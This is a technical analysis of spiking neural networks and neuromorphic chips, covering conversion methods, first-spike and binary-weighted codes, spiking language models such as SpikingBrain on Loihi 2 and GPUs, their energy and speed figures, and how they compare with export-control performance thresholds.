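Stöckl and Maass converted trained image networks by replacing each ordinary neuron with one of their spiking neurons and keeping the weights. ResNet50 uses ReLU, so binary-weighted spikes can represent its activations directly. EfficientNet-B7 mostly uses a smoother function with some negative outputs, which a rate code cannot easily represent. For that network, they trained a separate threshold, reset and spike value for each of 16 time steps.

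Stanojevic and colleagues converted VGG16 networks to spiking networks that use the ramp neuron and a first-spike code, then trained them further. To reduce the number of spikes, they added a penalty during training (L1 regularization) that made more neurons stay silent.

In the table, ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 categories, CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain small images in 10 and 100 categories, and PLACES365 contains scenes in 365 categories.

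| Network and task | Source | Ordinary accuracy | Spiking accuracy | Spikes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet | Stöckl and Maass | 85% | 83.57% | 2.1 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | Stöckl and Maass | 75.22% | 75.10% | 1.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR10, with penalty | Stanojevic and colleagues | 93.28% | 93.27% | 0.20 |
| VGG16, CIFAR100, with penalty | Stanojevic and colleagues | 72.20% | 72.20% | 0.24 |
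| VGG16, PLACES365, with penalty | Stanojevic and colleagues | 48.88% | 48.85% | 0.27 |
| VGG16, PLACES365, no penalty | Stanojevic and colleagues | 53.86% | 53.86% | 0.54 |

On ImageNet, the binary-weighted code was a large improvement on rate codes. The best earlier spiking network had reached 74.6% accuracy and needed about 550 time steps per image, whereas the converted EfficientNet could take a new image every 32 steps. But at two spikes per neuron, a network still performs roughly twice as many synaptic operations as an ordinary chip would perform MACs, if neurons that spike often and neurons that spike rarely have similar numbers of connections.

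The first-spike networks fire under 0.3 spikes per neuron, but only with the penalty, which cost five percentage points of accuracy on PLACES365. This spike rate is still too high for the hypothetical data-centre chip just below the export cut-offs, which could match an H100 only at 0.15 synaptic operations per MAC or fewer.

The saving does not come from timing either. In the ramp design, a neuron spikes if and only if the matching ReLU neuron has a non-zero output. A network with 0.2 spikes per neuron therefore corresponds to an ordinary network in which 80% of the outputs are zero, and an ordinary chip that skipped those zeros would need the same number of MACs. The first-spike code changes the kind of operation each connection needs but does not change how many are needed.

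Stanojevic and colleagues simulated all of this on GPUs. In *Fast and energy-efficient neuromorphic deep learning with first-spike times* (2019), Göltz, Kriener and colleagues used an analog chip, BrainScaleS-2, whose 512 neuron circuits run at least a thousand times as fast as biological neurons. They trained a network with 246 hidden neurons to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels to fit the chip. The output neuron that spiked first determined the answer.

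The chip reached 96.9% accuracy, half a percentage point less than the same network in software. It classified 20,800 images per second, or about half as many with data transfer included. Each image took 8.4 microjoules, excluding the energy used by the host computer and the programmable chip that fed in the data. A GPU running a different and more accurate network used 852 microjoules per image. These results are good evidence that first-spike codes work on physical hardware, but the network has only about 65,000 weights.

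### Larger networks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved to transformers, mostly by conversion. In *TTFSFormer*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed first-spike neurons for the transformer layers that aren't simple weighted sums. They believe they were the first to convert a transformer to a first-spike code, and report high accuracy with significantly lower energy consumption. *Training-Free ANN-to-SNN Conversion for High-Performance* (2025) reports converting transformers for images and text without retraining and with almost no loss of accuracy.

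One of the highest accuracies on ImageNet came from a network that does not use spike timing. *One-Timestep is Enough* (2025) proves that a neuron with several thresholds can do in one time step what a simple spiking neuron does in many. A transformer built from such neurons reached 88.8% in one time step, five points more than the converted EfficientNet. However, a signal with several levels is much like a graded spike, and a chip that sent it as a graded spike would need a MAC for each connection.

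Many other spiking networks also use timing very little. *TEFormer* (2026) points out that direct encoding, a widely used way of feeding images into them, largely suppresses variation between time steps.

### Delay, noise and waiting

The ramp network for CIFAR10 has 15 layers with 256 slots each, so one image takes 3,840 time steps. At Loihi 2's minimum of just under 200 nanoseconds per step, this takes about 0.8 milliseconds, or longer if the cores are busy. Stanojevic and colleagues found that, after further training, 16 slots per layer were enough for more than 90% accuracy, which would cut the time to about 0.05 milliseconds. In a separate test with continuous time, they shortened the windows by up to a factor of four and still exceeded 90%. Later training methods have reduced the delay considerably, but they lose up to about three points of accuracy on an easy task.

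A timing error does more damage in a binary-weighted code than in a first-spike code. If a first spike slips by one slot out of 256, the number changes from 200 to 199. If the spike worth 128 in a binary-weighted code slips by one step, it counts as 64, and the number falls by a quarter of the range. Stöckl and Maass nevertheless preferred a few coarse steps, because hardware has difficulty transmitting fine time differences. Loihi 2's barrier between time steps keeps spikes in the right step.

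Analog chips can't avoid timing errors, so designers train networks to tolerate them. Göltz and colleagues ran each example on the chip, measured when the neurons spiked and used those times to calculate the weight changes. In simulations, this made training insensitive to random differences between neuron circuits. Stanojevic and colleagues found that random shifts in spike times lowered accuracy, and that training with this noise present recovered most of the loss.

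Each layer also has to wait for the one before it. *Otters++* (2026) explains that an input spike's information is lost if it arrives after the receiving neuron has fired. To prevent this, the design gives each layer its own time window and blocks it from firing until the previous layer's window ends. The delay therefore grows with the number of layers, even if most spikes come early.

Designers have reduced the effect of this wait on throughput by pipelining, so that early layers start on the next image while later layers finish the current one. Sakemi, Takeuchi and colleagues (2026) trained a 20-layer network to work this way in *Scalable Training of Continuous-Time Spiking Neural Networks with Differentiable Spike-Time Discretization*. Pipelining doesn't shorten the wait for any single answer, so it helps little when each input depends on the previous answer. Narrower windows shorten that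 wait, but they generally lowered accuracy in these experiments.

### Why first-spike networks are hard to train

If a neuron's potential crosses the threshold at a slope of 0.5, a change of 0.01 in the potential moves the spike by 0.02. When eight layers in a row double an error like this, it grows 256-fold and training becomes unstable. Stanojevic and colleagues identified this as a main reason earlier deep first-spike networks had failed. They fixed the slope at 1 for every neuron, and the spiking network then followed the same path through training as the equivalent ReLU network. Their method doesn't yet cover continuous input such as video, or skip connections, which carry signals past some layers and are standard in many deep networks.

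Memory was another obstacle, because calculating exactly when a neuron fires requires a program to consider every interval between its input spikes and store the results for backpropagation. Sakemi and colleagues approximate the spikes with weighted events at a small number of fixed times, usually 10 to 20. This reduced peak memory by a factor of up to 100 and training time by a factor of up to 20. The method also controls spike times more directly than surrogate gradients do. They used it to train a nine-layer network on CIFAR10 and a 20-layer network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, using a single GPU. These are still small tasks, and conversion remains the usual route to larger ones. *LC-TTFS* (2023) recommends conversion because direct training often fails to converge in deep networks.

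According to *Matterhorn*, a neuron that never fires passes on no information and cannot learn effectively. Sakemi and colleagues therefore add a penalty that encourages every neuron to fire. Stanojevic and colleagues instead used a penalty that discourages firing to reduce spikes per neuron from 0.38 to 0.20 on CIFAR10.

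## Language models on spiking hardware

Researchers have run language models on spiking chips and have built spiking language models that run on GPUs. They have measured the speed and energy use of the models on spiking chips, but the largest one with detailed figures has only 370 million weights. The spiking models on GPUs have up to 76 billion weights, but researchers have only calculated or simulated their energy savings.

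A language model can process many of a prompt's tokens, or pieces of text, in parallel during a phase called prefill. It must then generate its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A chip can be fast in one phase and slow in the other.

### A small model on one SpiNNaker2 chip

In *Language Modeling on a SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic Chip*, Nazeer, Schöne and colleagues (2023) ran what they call the first language model on a neuromorphic device. The model has three layers of neurons that retain information about earlier words. Each neuron keeps a running value and sends it to other neurons only when it exceeds a threshold. Because these graded spikes carry values, each connection they pass through requires a MAC. The chip's Arm processors performed these MACs. Its MAC arrays were not used because they could not have skipped the neurons that sent nothing.

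To fit the model on one chip, the group removed 95% of its connections. The remaining weights still took up 88 of the 96 KB available for data in each core. The chip has to store each weight's position as well as its value. If the position and the value take four bytes each, the 150 cores in use held at most about 1.7 million weights.

The model had a perplexity of 81.4 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which means its average uncertainty about the next word was equivalent to an even choice among about 81 words. Nazeer and colleagues compare this result with those of older recurrent networks, not modern language models.

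An Nvidia A100 running the same network with one input at a time used 1.19 joules and took 20 milliseconds. SpiNNaker2 used 0.065 joules, 18 times less, but took 170 milliseconds. These figures were measured, but an A100 processing a single input leaves most of its hardware idle while drawing 60 watts. SpiNNaker2 had no memory left to process a second input at the same time.

### 370 million weights on 24 Loihi 2 chips

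The model in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* is about 200 times as large. It has 24 blocks, each of which fits on one chip. Each matrix has one constant, and its weights are that constant, its negative or zero. Multiplying by the matrix therefore only requires adding, subtracting or skipping inputs, then rescaling the result once.

The model also has no attention, the part of a transformer that compares each token with all earlier ones. Instead, each block keeps a memory of 1,024 numbers and updates it with every token. The model's neurons exchange 16-bit numbers, so running it tests spiking hardware but not computation with all-or-nothing spikes.

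The table compares it with similar-sized models on two GPUs. The Jetson Orin Nano is a small Nvidia board for robots and other devices, and it draws at most 15 watts. The ranges cover text lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens.

| Hardware and model | Tokens per second, generating | Millijoules per token, generating | Tokens per second, prefill | Millijoules per token, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
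| 24 Loihi 2 chips, measured | 41.5 | 405 | 6,632 | 3.7 |
| 24 Loihi 2 chips, estimated from a test on one chip | 71.3 | 59 | 13,965 | 2.8 |
| Jetson, transformer with 400 million weights | 12.8–15.2 | 719–1,200 | 849–3,153 | 6.8–11.7 |
| H100, same model as on Loihi 2 | 13.2–13.5 | 9,800–10,100 | 11,400–84,600 | 0.9–6.1 |
| H100, transformer with 370 million weights | 20.9–22.9 | 5,500–8,200 | 21,600–60,500 | 3.8–11.3 |

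The Loihi 2 system generated text almost three times as fast as the Jetson and used about half the energy per token. An estimate from a single chip had put the speed 1.7 times higher and the energy nearly seven times lower. The estimate assumed that the other 23 chips would draw very little power while one worked. Multiplying energy per token by tokens per second gives about 17 watts for generation, when the chips take turns, and 25 watts for prefill, when they all work at once, so the system drew about two thirds as much power with one chip busy as with all 24.

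The measured system also lacked the layers that turn tokens into numbers and numbers back into tokens. Adding them would bring the total to 31 chips.

The 24 Loihi 2 chips generated text faster than an H100, although their combined score is about 130 if each synaptic operation counts as a MAC, and the H100 scores 16,000. But the H100 was no faster than the far smaller Jetson, which suggests that software limited its speed. Running a model with 370 million weights at 13.4 tokens per second, it performed about five billion MACs per second out of a possible thousand trillion. In prefill, where it had more work to do at once, the H100 was up to 13 times as fast as the Loihi 2 system.

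The model's other weakness is its low accuracy. In a GPU simulation of the chip's arithmetic, it averaged 39.8% on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 41.1% for an ordinary transformer of the same size and 51.1% for a Qwen model with 500 million weights. On WinoGrande, where each question has two possible answers, it scored 50.1%, about the same as random guessing. However, fitting the model to Loihi 2 did not reduce its accuracy in the simulation. It had averaged 39.6% before.

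Later papers tend to cite more favorable figures. *SpikeMLLM* (2026) and *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) both cite up to ten times less energy use and four times the throughput for a model of this type on several Loihi 2 chips, compared with small GPUs. For generation, these figures are closer to the single-chip estimate than to the 24-chip measurement.

### Projections for sparser models

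*Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains the same type of model to send fewer messages. Before each matrix multiplication, the model sets every value between −Δ and Δ to zero and moves the others towards zero by Δ. If Δ is 0.2, 0.15 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.6 and −0.5 becomes −0.3. Training adjusts Δ separately for each matrix and penalizes nonzero values.

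In a preliminary test, accuracy fell most when zeros were forced on the final output layer and on the matrices that update the model's memory. Forcing zeros on a large matrix late in each block had little effect. With the trained thresholds, the whole model needed up to 76% fewer MACs, with little loss of performance.

Richter and colleagues project that Loihi 2 would generate text 5.4 times as fast with this sparse model as with the original and complete prefill 3.5 times as fast. They started from measurements of the original model and calculated the effect of skipping zeros, without running the sparse model on the chip. Cutting MACs by 76% would ideally make the chip 4.2 times as fast, so the projected 5.4 must include other savings, presumably in messages between chips.

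The headline projection of a 37-fold speed-up over a small GPU seems to describe prefill on short prompts. For 500 tokens, the 24 chips were already 10.6 times as fast as the Jetson running the 500-million-weight Qwen model, and 10.6 × 3.5 is 37. The same arithmetic gives a factor of about 17 for generation, which is still a large gain if a real chip can achieve it.

Other recent results are also calculated rather than measured, or come from different hardware. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) applies the sparsest kind of time code to language. Its model is competitive with its non-spiking counterpart on tests of understanding and common sense, but clearly worse at language modelling, especially on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The efficiency estimate is based on spike counts, and no one has measured the model on a neuromorphic chip.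 *SpikeMLLM* cites a spiking model with 1.5 billion weights that was 19.8 times as energy-efficient as a GPU and 2.2 times as fast, but that model ran on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits users can rewire, rather than a spiking processor.

### Darwin Monkey and DeepSeek

Zhejiang University said in 2025 that its spiking computer, Darwin Monkey, had run a DeepSeek model. If this was DeepSeek's full-size model, it would be by far the largest run on spiking hardware. But the DeepSeek name also covers distilled versions with 7 or 8 billion weights, which are ordinary Qwen and Llama models trained on the full-size model's answers. A claim to have run DeepSeek is hard to assess without knowing the number of weights, the speed, the energy use and the share of the work done by the spiking chips.

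The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) cites Darwin Monkey and Hala Point as evidence that spiking machines can reach substantial sizes, but concludes that no current neuromorphic chip can run a language model of the size that leading companies use. It estimates that the largest spiking language models shown so far are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those in commercial use.

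### How SpikingBrain turns numbers into spikes

*SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, converts Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary open model, into spiking models with 7 and 76 billion weights. These models encode the inputs to their large matrices, which account for most of the arithmetic, as spikes.

The conversion first sets a threshold for a group of inputs by dividing their average size by a constant, k, which is normally 3. It then divides each input by the threshold and rounds the result to a whole number, the spike count. The three inputs from the example neuron, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, have an average of 0.467, so the threshold is 0.156.

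| Input | Input ÷ threshold | Spike count | Count in binary | Spikes sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.14 | 5 | 101 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3.21 | 3 | 011 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 1 | 001 | 1 |

The neuron sends the count in the binary-weighted code described earlier, using negative spikes for negative inputs. With weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, the receiving neuron adds up 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 4.3. Multiplying by the threshold gives 0.67, which differs from the ordinary neuron's 0.71 because of rounding. The chip performs five additions instead of three MACs.

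Because the threshold follows the average, a group of large inputs does not produce too many spikes, and a group of small inputs still produces some. A larger k improves accuracy but produces more spikes.

A GPU multiplies the weights by the whole-number spike counts in one step, which gives the same result as processing the spikes individually. Researchers can therefore test the accuracy of the spiking version on a GPU, but not its energy use.

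### Where the speed and the errors come from

The 7-billion-parameter model became known for a more than hundredfold speed-up in time to first token on a prompt of four million tokens, but this figure is an extrapolation. At one million tokens, where Pan and colleagues could measure both models on 32 H100s, the speed-up was 26.5-fold.

It comes from a change to attention. In a standard transformer, doubling the length of a prompt quadruples the number of comparisons between tokens. SpikingBrain-7B uses linear attention in half its layers. From each token, a layer calculates a query q, a key k and a value v, which are all short lists of numbers. It adds the product of key and value to a table of fixed size, S, and uses the query to read from it:

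S[t] = S[t−1] + k[t]ᵀ v[t]

o[t] = q[t] S[t]

In half of the layers, the work per token stays the same however long the text is. The other half compare each token only with roughly the previous 4,000 tokens.

Pan and colleagues tested the changes separately on a smaller model with 1.7 billion weights. With a prompt of 128,000 tokens, the original model took 12.6 seconds to produce its first token, and a version with a mix of linear and windowed attention took 4.7 seconds. Adding spikes changed neither time, because the GPU does the same work either way, so none of the measured speed-up is due to spikes.

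The new attention also causes most of the loss in accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the small model's score fell from 61.8% to 56.1% with the new attention and to 54.9% with both the new attention and spikes. Spikes alone lowered it by only 0.6 points. The 7-billion-parameter model without spikes scored 65.8%, compared with 74.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. On a separate set of seven tests, adding spikes and eight-bit weights reduced its average from 70.0% to 68.8%. The 76-billion-parameter model's average fell slightly more, from 73.0% to 71.3%. These small losses are good evidence that a large model can work with spike-coded inputs.

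*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with 5 billion weights, converted from Qwen3-4B. The new model combines an improved linear attention with layers that compare each token only with selected blocks of earlier text. Over eight tests, Qwen3-4B averaged 65.9%, the new model 63.9% and its spiking version 63.5%. The gap was larger on harder tasks. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, a version of the new model trained to reason scored 33%, compared with 77% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Further training raised the new model's score to 47%.

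SpikingBrain2.0 produced its first token ten times as fast as Qwen3-4B on a four-million-token prompt, again because of its attention mechanism. The advantage is smaller at more ordinary prompt lengths and can disappear. After a 128,000-token prompt, SpikingBrain2.0 took 9.0 milliseconds to generate each further token, while Qwen3-4B took 6.3.

### Too many spikes to save operations

Pan and colleagues report that SpikingBrain-7B reaches 69% sparsity over a window of three time steps. The remaining 31% activity rate, multiplied by three steps, gives 0.93 spikes per input. This is slightly too low, because about 6% of the counts are above 7 and need more than three binary digits. Including those, the average is 1.13 spikes per input.

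All the connections in these matrices remain, so c is 1 and s × T × c is 1.13. The spiking version performs more additions than the ordinary model performs MACs. An ordinary chip could also skip the 18% of inputs that round to zero, which would reduce its MAC count to 0.82 of the original.

The second model is busier. Its spike sequences have seven steps and an activity rate of 35.7%, or 2.5 spikes per input.

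The table shows the score a spiking chip would need to match a fully used H100, calculated from the earlier condition s × T × c ≤ R ÷ D.

| Model | s × T × c | Score needed to match an H100 |
|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | 1.13 | 18,000 |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 2.5 | 40,000 |
| Sparse model by Richter and colleagues, with graded spikes | 0.24 | 3,800 |

A chip for either SpikingBrain model would score far above the upper cut-off of 4,800. A chip for the sparse model by Richter and colleagues would score much lower, at 3,800, because the model sends each number as a single message and leaves out three quarters of the numbers. A data-centre chip with that score would still reach the lower tier if its density was at least 1.6. The hypothetical 800 mm² chip just below the cut-offs could perform only 0.15 operations per MAC, so even this model is not quite sparse enough for it.

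### Two estimates of SpikingBrain's energy use

Pan and colleagues calculate a 97.7% reduction in energy for SpikingBrain-7B compared with 16-bit floating-point MACs, and 85.2% compared with eight-bit MACs. They multiply 1.13 spikes by 0.03 picojoules for an eight-bit addition to get 0.034 picojoules, then compare this with 1.5 picojoules for a 16-bit MAC and 0.23 picojoules for an eight-bit MAC.

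This calculation leaves out the energy used to read memory. With the earlier figure of 8 picojoules for reading a weight from a small on-chip memory, an eight-bit MAC uses 8.2 picojoules in total. The spiking version uses 9.1 picojoules if the chip reads the weight again for every spike, and 6.6 if it reads the weight once per input and skips the silent inputs. The second method saves about a fifth of the energy, but nearly all of that saving comes from skipping inputs that an ordinary chip could skip as well. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is idealized. They note that memory delivers data in blocks, so a chip may also have to fetch the weights of silent inputs, and that circuits without a clock need extra logic to coordinate their operations.

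The SpikingBrain2.0 paper describes a spiking circuit that, in a simulation at the level of logic gates, needed 71% less area than a conventional eight-bit design and 46.5% less power at 500 MHz. But the spiking circuit takes in each number one binary digit at a time, over seven steps, and the comparison doesn't include how quickly either design computes. If both arrays are the same size and the conventional one finishes a multiplication in one cycle, the spiking one would use 3.7 times as much energy for the same result and need about twice the area to work at the same speed.

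### Memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic

A model with 7 billion weights performs about 7 billion MACs in its matrices to generate one token. With eight-bit weights, the chip also has to read 7 billion bytes, so it performs only one MAC for each byte it reads.

An H100 can perform about a thousand trillion eight-bit MACs per second, enough to process more than 140,000 tokens per second. Its external memory delivers only about three trillion bytes per second, so it can supply the model's weights only about 430 times per second. This limits a single user to about 430 tokens per second and leaves more than 99% of the arithmetic capacity unused.

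Data centres keep a GPU's arithmetic units busy by serving many users together. The GPU reads each weight once and applies it to every user's current token, so roughly 300 users are enough to keep the units busy. Prefill has the same effect because the prompt's tokens share each weight. *Neuromorphic Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explores another approach, using models that fill in a block of tokens together instead of one at a time. Its speed and energy figures come from formulas, both for GPU-like systems with external memory and for neuromorphic systems with on-chip memory.

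Total processing performance measures only arithmetic. Two chips with the same MAC units get the same score even if one can read its memory ten times as fast and so generate text for a single user ten times as fast. An H100 generating text for a single user uses 0.3% of its peak arithmetic throughput. An ordinary chip with a score of about 50 could match its speed, as could a chip running SpikingBrain-7B with a score of about 55, as long as the weights arrived fast enough.

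The results on Loihi 2 fit this explanation. Its cores read weights from their own memories, and Hala Point can move 16 petabytes per second in total this way, about 5,000 times as much as an H100. This can let a low-scoring system generate text quickly for one user. But the advantage comes from where the memory is located and would remain if the chip did not use spikes. IBM's non-spiking NorthPole chip also keeps its weights next to its arithmetic units.

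### Tens of thousands of chips for a large model

Fast on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon. A Loihi 2 chip can hold about 17 million eight-bit weights. The planned 31-chip system for the 370-million-parameter model would hold only about 12 million weights per chip, even though each weight has three possible values. The table uses both densities.

| Model size | Chips at 17 million weights each | Chips at 12 million weights each |
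|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 420 | 590 |
| 76 billion weights | 4,500 | 6,400 |
| 1 trillion weights | 60,000 | 84,000 |

A trillion weights would fill about 52 Hala Point machines, which together could draw about 135 kilowatts. Thirteen H100s with 80 GB of memory each could store the same weights. These counts leave no room for the data the model stores about the text it is processing.

Storing weights with fewer bits would, in theory, reduce the number of chips needed. At two bits each, 7 billion weights would fit on about 105 Loihi 2 chips and a trillion on 15,000. But a block of the model still filled a chip when its weights were three-valued, which suggests that Loihi 2 can't easily take advantage of smaller weights.

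SpiNNaker2 avoids the problem by giving each chip 2 GB of external memory. Four chips could hold 7 billion weights, and 500 could hold a trillion. But each chip then has to fetch its weights from outside, as a GPU does, and loses the advantage of local memory.

### Messages between chips

When researchers spread the 370-million-parameter model over 24 chips, each chip had to send only 1,024 numbers to the next for each token, or about 2 KB at 16 bits per number. On Hala Point, each chip's share of the bandwidth between chips is about 4 GB per second, enough to send 2 KB in half a microsecond.

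Generation took about 10 milliseconds longer per token than predicted from the single-chip test, or 0.4 milliseconds per block. Waiting for all the chips to finish each time step is a more plausible cause than the volume of data, which could explain a delay this long only if the links in the 24-chip system were hundreds of times slower. The slowdown leveled off after about five chips, so adding more blocks should not make each step slower.

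A larger model, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of SpikingBrain, would have to split each layer across several chips. Each of its 28 layers holds about 250 million weights, enough to fill 15 Loihi 2 chips. All 15 chips would need the same inputs, and the layer could not finish until the slowest chip did. In the measured system, the only layer to be split this way was the output layer, which its designers planned to spread over seven chips.

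Coding the messages as spikes could increase the energy needed to send them. Under the energy figures that Yan and colleagues assumed, sending an eight-bit number as part of a regular block takes 2 picojoules, while sending it as 1.13 separate spikes takes 3.4. At SpikingBrain2.0's 2.5 spikes per number, it would take 7.5. Graded spikes need fewer messages and silent neurons send none, so Richter and colleagues expect their sparse model to reduce traffic as well as arithmetic.

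### Ordinary models also skip work

A fair comparison has to include the ways GPUs already avoid operations. The most important is mixture-of-experts, in which some layers have several alternative versions, called experts, and a small network chooses which of them to use for each token. SpikingBrain-76B has 16 such experts in most layers, plus one that is always active, and uses about 12 billion of its 76 billion weights (16%) for each token. This saving is far larger than the saving from its spikes, and it needs no special hardware, because a GPU can run the chosen experts as dense matrices and skip the rest.

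Spiking chips can use experts too, and the chips that hold inactive experts would receive no messages. But all 76 billion weights must still be stored, so a machine with only on-chip memory would need 4,500 chips, most of them idle at any moment. The power that Loihi 2 chips draw while idle suggests that such a machine would use a lot of power.

Using fewer bits per number can also make both spiking and conventional hardware more efficient. On H100 GPUs, an eight-bit floating-point version of SpikingBrain2.0 cut the wait for the first token by a factor of 2.5 on a 250,000-token prompt, with less loss of accuracy than the spiking version. In single-user generation, using four bits per weight instead of eight roughly doubles the maximum speed that memory allows.

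Event-driven chips have an advantage over GPUs when zeros appear in unpredictable places. As Richter and colleagues explain, a GPU's processing units work in lockstep, and its memory is fastest at reading long continuous stretches. If the zeros change with every token, finding and skipping them can take as long as multiplying by them. A chip like Loihi 2 doesn't have to search for the zeros, because they generate no messages.

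The savings from skipping zeros depend on how many zeros a language model can have and still perform well. Earlier methods have produced more than 90% zeros in some parts of a model, but far fewer across the whole. The 76% reduction in MACs that Richter and colleagues report is a fairer figure because it covers all of the model's matrices. With that reduction, an event-driven chip would need about a quarter of the operations to do the same work. If the same reduction were possible in a mixture-of-experts model as sparse as SpikingBrain-76B, the chip would perform about 4% of the operations of a fully dense model, compared with 16% on a GPU.

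## Where spiking models get their training

Spiking language models get nearly all of their training on ordinary AI chips. SpikingBrain started as an already trained Qwen model, and about 99% of the operations used to train its smaller version took place before the Chinese Academy of Sciences began converting the Qwen model. Loihi and SpiNNaker2 can train networks without other hardware, but so far only networks a tiny fraction of SpikingBrain's size.

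### Why a spike blocks backpropagation

Backpropagation needs the slope of each neuron's output, meaning how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) explain in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* why a spike has no useful slope. The output is 0 below the threshold and 1 above it, so the slope is zero on both sides. At the threshold, the output jumps and the slope is undefined.

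In step 1 of the earlier example, the first input spikes and raises the neuron's potential to 0.6, short of the threshold of 1. Suppose the neuron should have spiked. Raising the weight from 0.6 to 0.61 raises the potential to 0.61, but the neuron still doesn't spike, so the error stays the same. The gradient, which is the effect of a small change in the weight on the error, is therefore zero, and training doesn't change the weight.

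A surrogate gradient is a made-up slope that replaces a spike's real slope during the backward pass. The neuron still sends all-or-nothing spikes, but the training calculation treats them as gradual. Rectangles and triangles are common shapes for the surrogate, according to *Towards Memory- and Time-Efficient Backpropagation for Training Spiking Neural Networks* (2023). A simple triangle gives a slope of 1 at the threshold and falls to 0 at potentials of 0 and 2. If a weight of 0.6 produces a potential of 0.6, the slope is 0.6. With an error signal of 1 and corrections of a tenth of the gradient, the weight rises by 0.06 to 0.66. Further corrections take it to 0.73, 0.80, 0.88, 0.97 and 1.06, where the potential passes the threshold and the neuron spikes.

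Neftci and colleagues found that researchers had succeeded with substitute gradients of many different shapes, so the exact shape doesn't seem to matter much. But the substitute still differs from the true gradient, and *Event-Driven Learning for Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) warns that this mismatch can leave training stuck at a solution that works poorly on new data.

### Training over many time steps

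A spiking neuron's potential also depends on earlier time steps, so training has to trace errors back through time. In step 3 of the example, the potential of 1.086 is 0.6 from the latest spike plus 0.486 left over from step 1. Raising the first weight by 0.01 would raise the potential by 0.0181, because the weight counts once in full and once after two rounds of decay.

To calculate such effects, a program treats the network at each time step as a separate copy with the same weights, and runs backpropagation through all the copies. A GPU normally performs every MAC in every copy, including those for silent neurons, so T time steps take T times as much computation as one.

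Memory use also grows, because the program must keep each neuron's state at every step until it propagates the errors back. Over 100 steps, a layer of 1,000 neurons needs 100,000 stored values instead of 1,000. Neftci and colleagues describe an alternative that carries the gradient information forward and stores no history. Its exact form needs a number of values proportional to the cube of the layer's size, or about a billion for the same layer, but approximations need far fewer.

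For an ordinary language model, the usual estimate of training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training takes three MACs, or six operations, per weight per token. The forward pass uses one MAC. The backward pass uses two, one to pass the error to the previous layer and one to calculate the weight's correction. Training a spiking model directly over T time steps on GPUs would multiply this total by T.

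### Conversion from an ordinary model

Conversion avoids the extra factor because the developer starts with a trained ordinary network and then adds the spikes. *A Comprehensive Review of Spiking Neural Networks* calls this method shadow training and lists it, along with backpropagation through time, among the most common ways to train spiking networks.

For SpikingBrain-7B, Pan and colleagues had to change the attention as well as add spikes. They proceeded in three stages.

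1. They copied the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, including those that calculate queries, keys and values, into the new attention layers. The new attention approximates the same table of comparisons between tokens, which gives training a good starting point. They then trained the whole model further on about 150 billion tokens, 100 billion of them in sequences of 8,000 and the rest in sequences of 32,000 and 128,000.
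2. They trained it on 1.15 million examples of questions, conversations and worked reasoning.
3. They set the constants for eight-bit weights and spike counts with 128 samples of text. This took about an hour and a half on one GPU.

The third stage applied spike coding to the model from the first stage, so neither the spiking version nor the non-spiking version whose scores were compared had gone through the second stage.

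Pan and colleagues created the experts of the 76-billion-parameter model by making copies of a layer's weights. Further training on about 160 billion tokens then made the copies specialize.

Their coding also allows training with the spikes in place. A GPU calculates the whole spike count in one step and treats the rounding as having a slope of 1, which is a simple kind of surrogate gradient. The GPU doesn't need a copy of the network for each time step, so the factor T, the number of time steps, disappears.

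### SpikingBrain's training in operations

The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) puts the original training at 18 trillion tokens. The table applies the formula above, with the number of weights each model uses per token.

| Training | Weights per token | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original training | 7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.6 × 10²³ |
| SpikingBrain-7B, continued training | 7 billion | 150 billion | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
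| SpikingBrain-7B, training on examples | 7 billion | at most 9.4 billion | at most 4 × 10²⁰ |
| SpikingBrain-76B, continued training | 12 billion | 160 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |

The continued training accounts for 0.8% of the operations behind SpikingBrain-7B and 1.5% of those behind SpikingBrain-76B. Adding the spikes takes almost no computation. Even at full eight-bit speed, an H100 would perform only about 10¹⁹ operations in an hour and a half, less than 0.002% of the total.

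These figures are rough because the formula omits the comparisons between tokens in attention. The 0.8% is more reliable than the totals because it depends almost entirely on the two token counts.

All of this was conventional computation, done without neuromorphic chips. The Qwen team trained a standard transformer, almost certainly on GPUs, and Pan and colleagues used hundreds of C550 GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. In a speed test, each C550 processed 1,558 tokens per second while training the 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 150 billion tokens take about 27,000 GPU-hours, or a little over four days on 256 GPUs, the number Pan and colleagues used for the longest sequences.

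Pan and colleagues say that their method needs less than 2% of the computation of training from scratch. That is fair for the computation they did themselves, but the method relies on training the Qwen team had already done. The saving also doesn't come from spikes, since a developer who changed only the attention would benefit in the same way.

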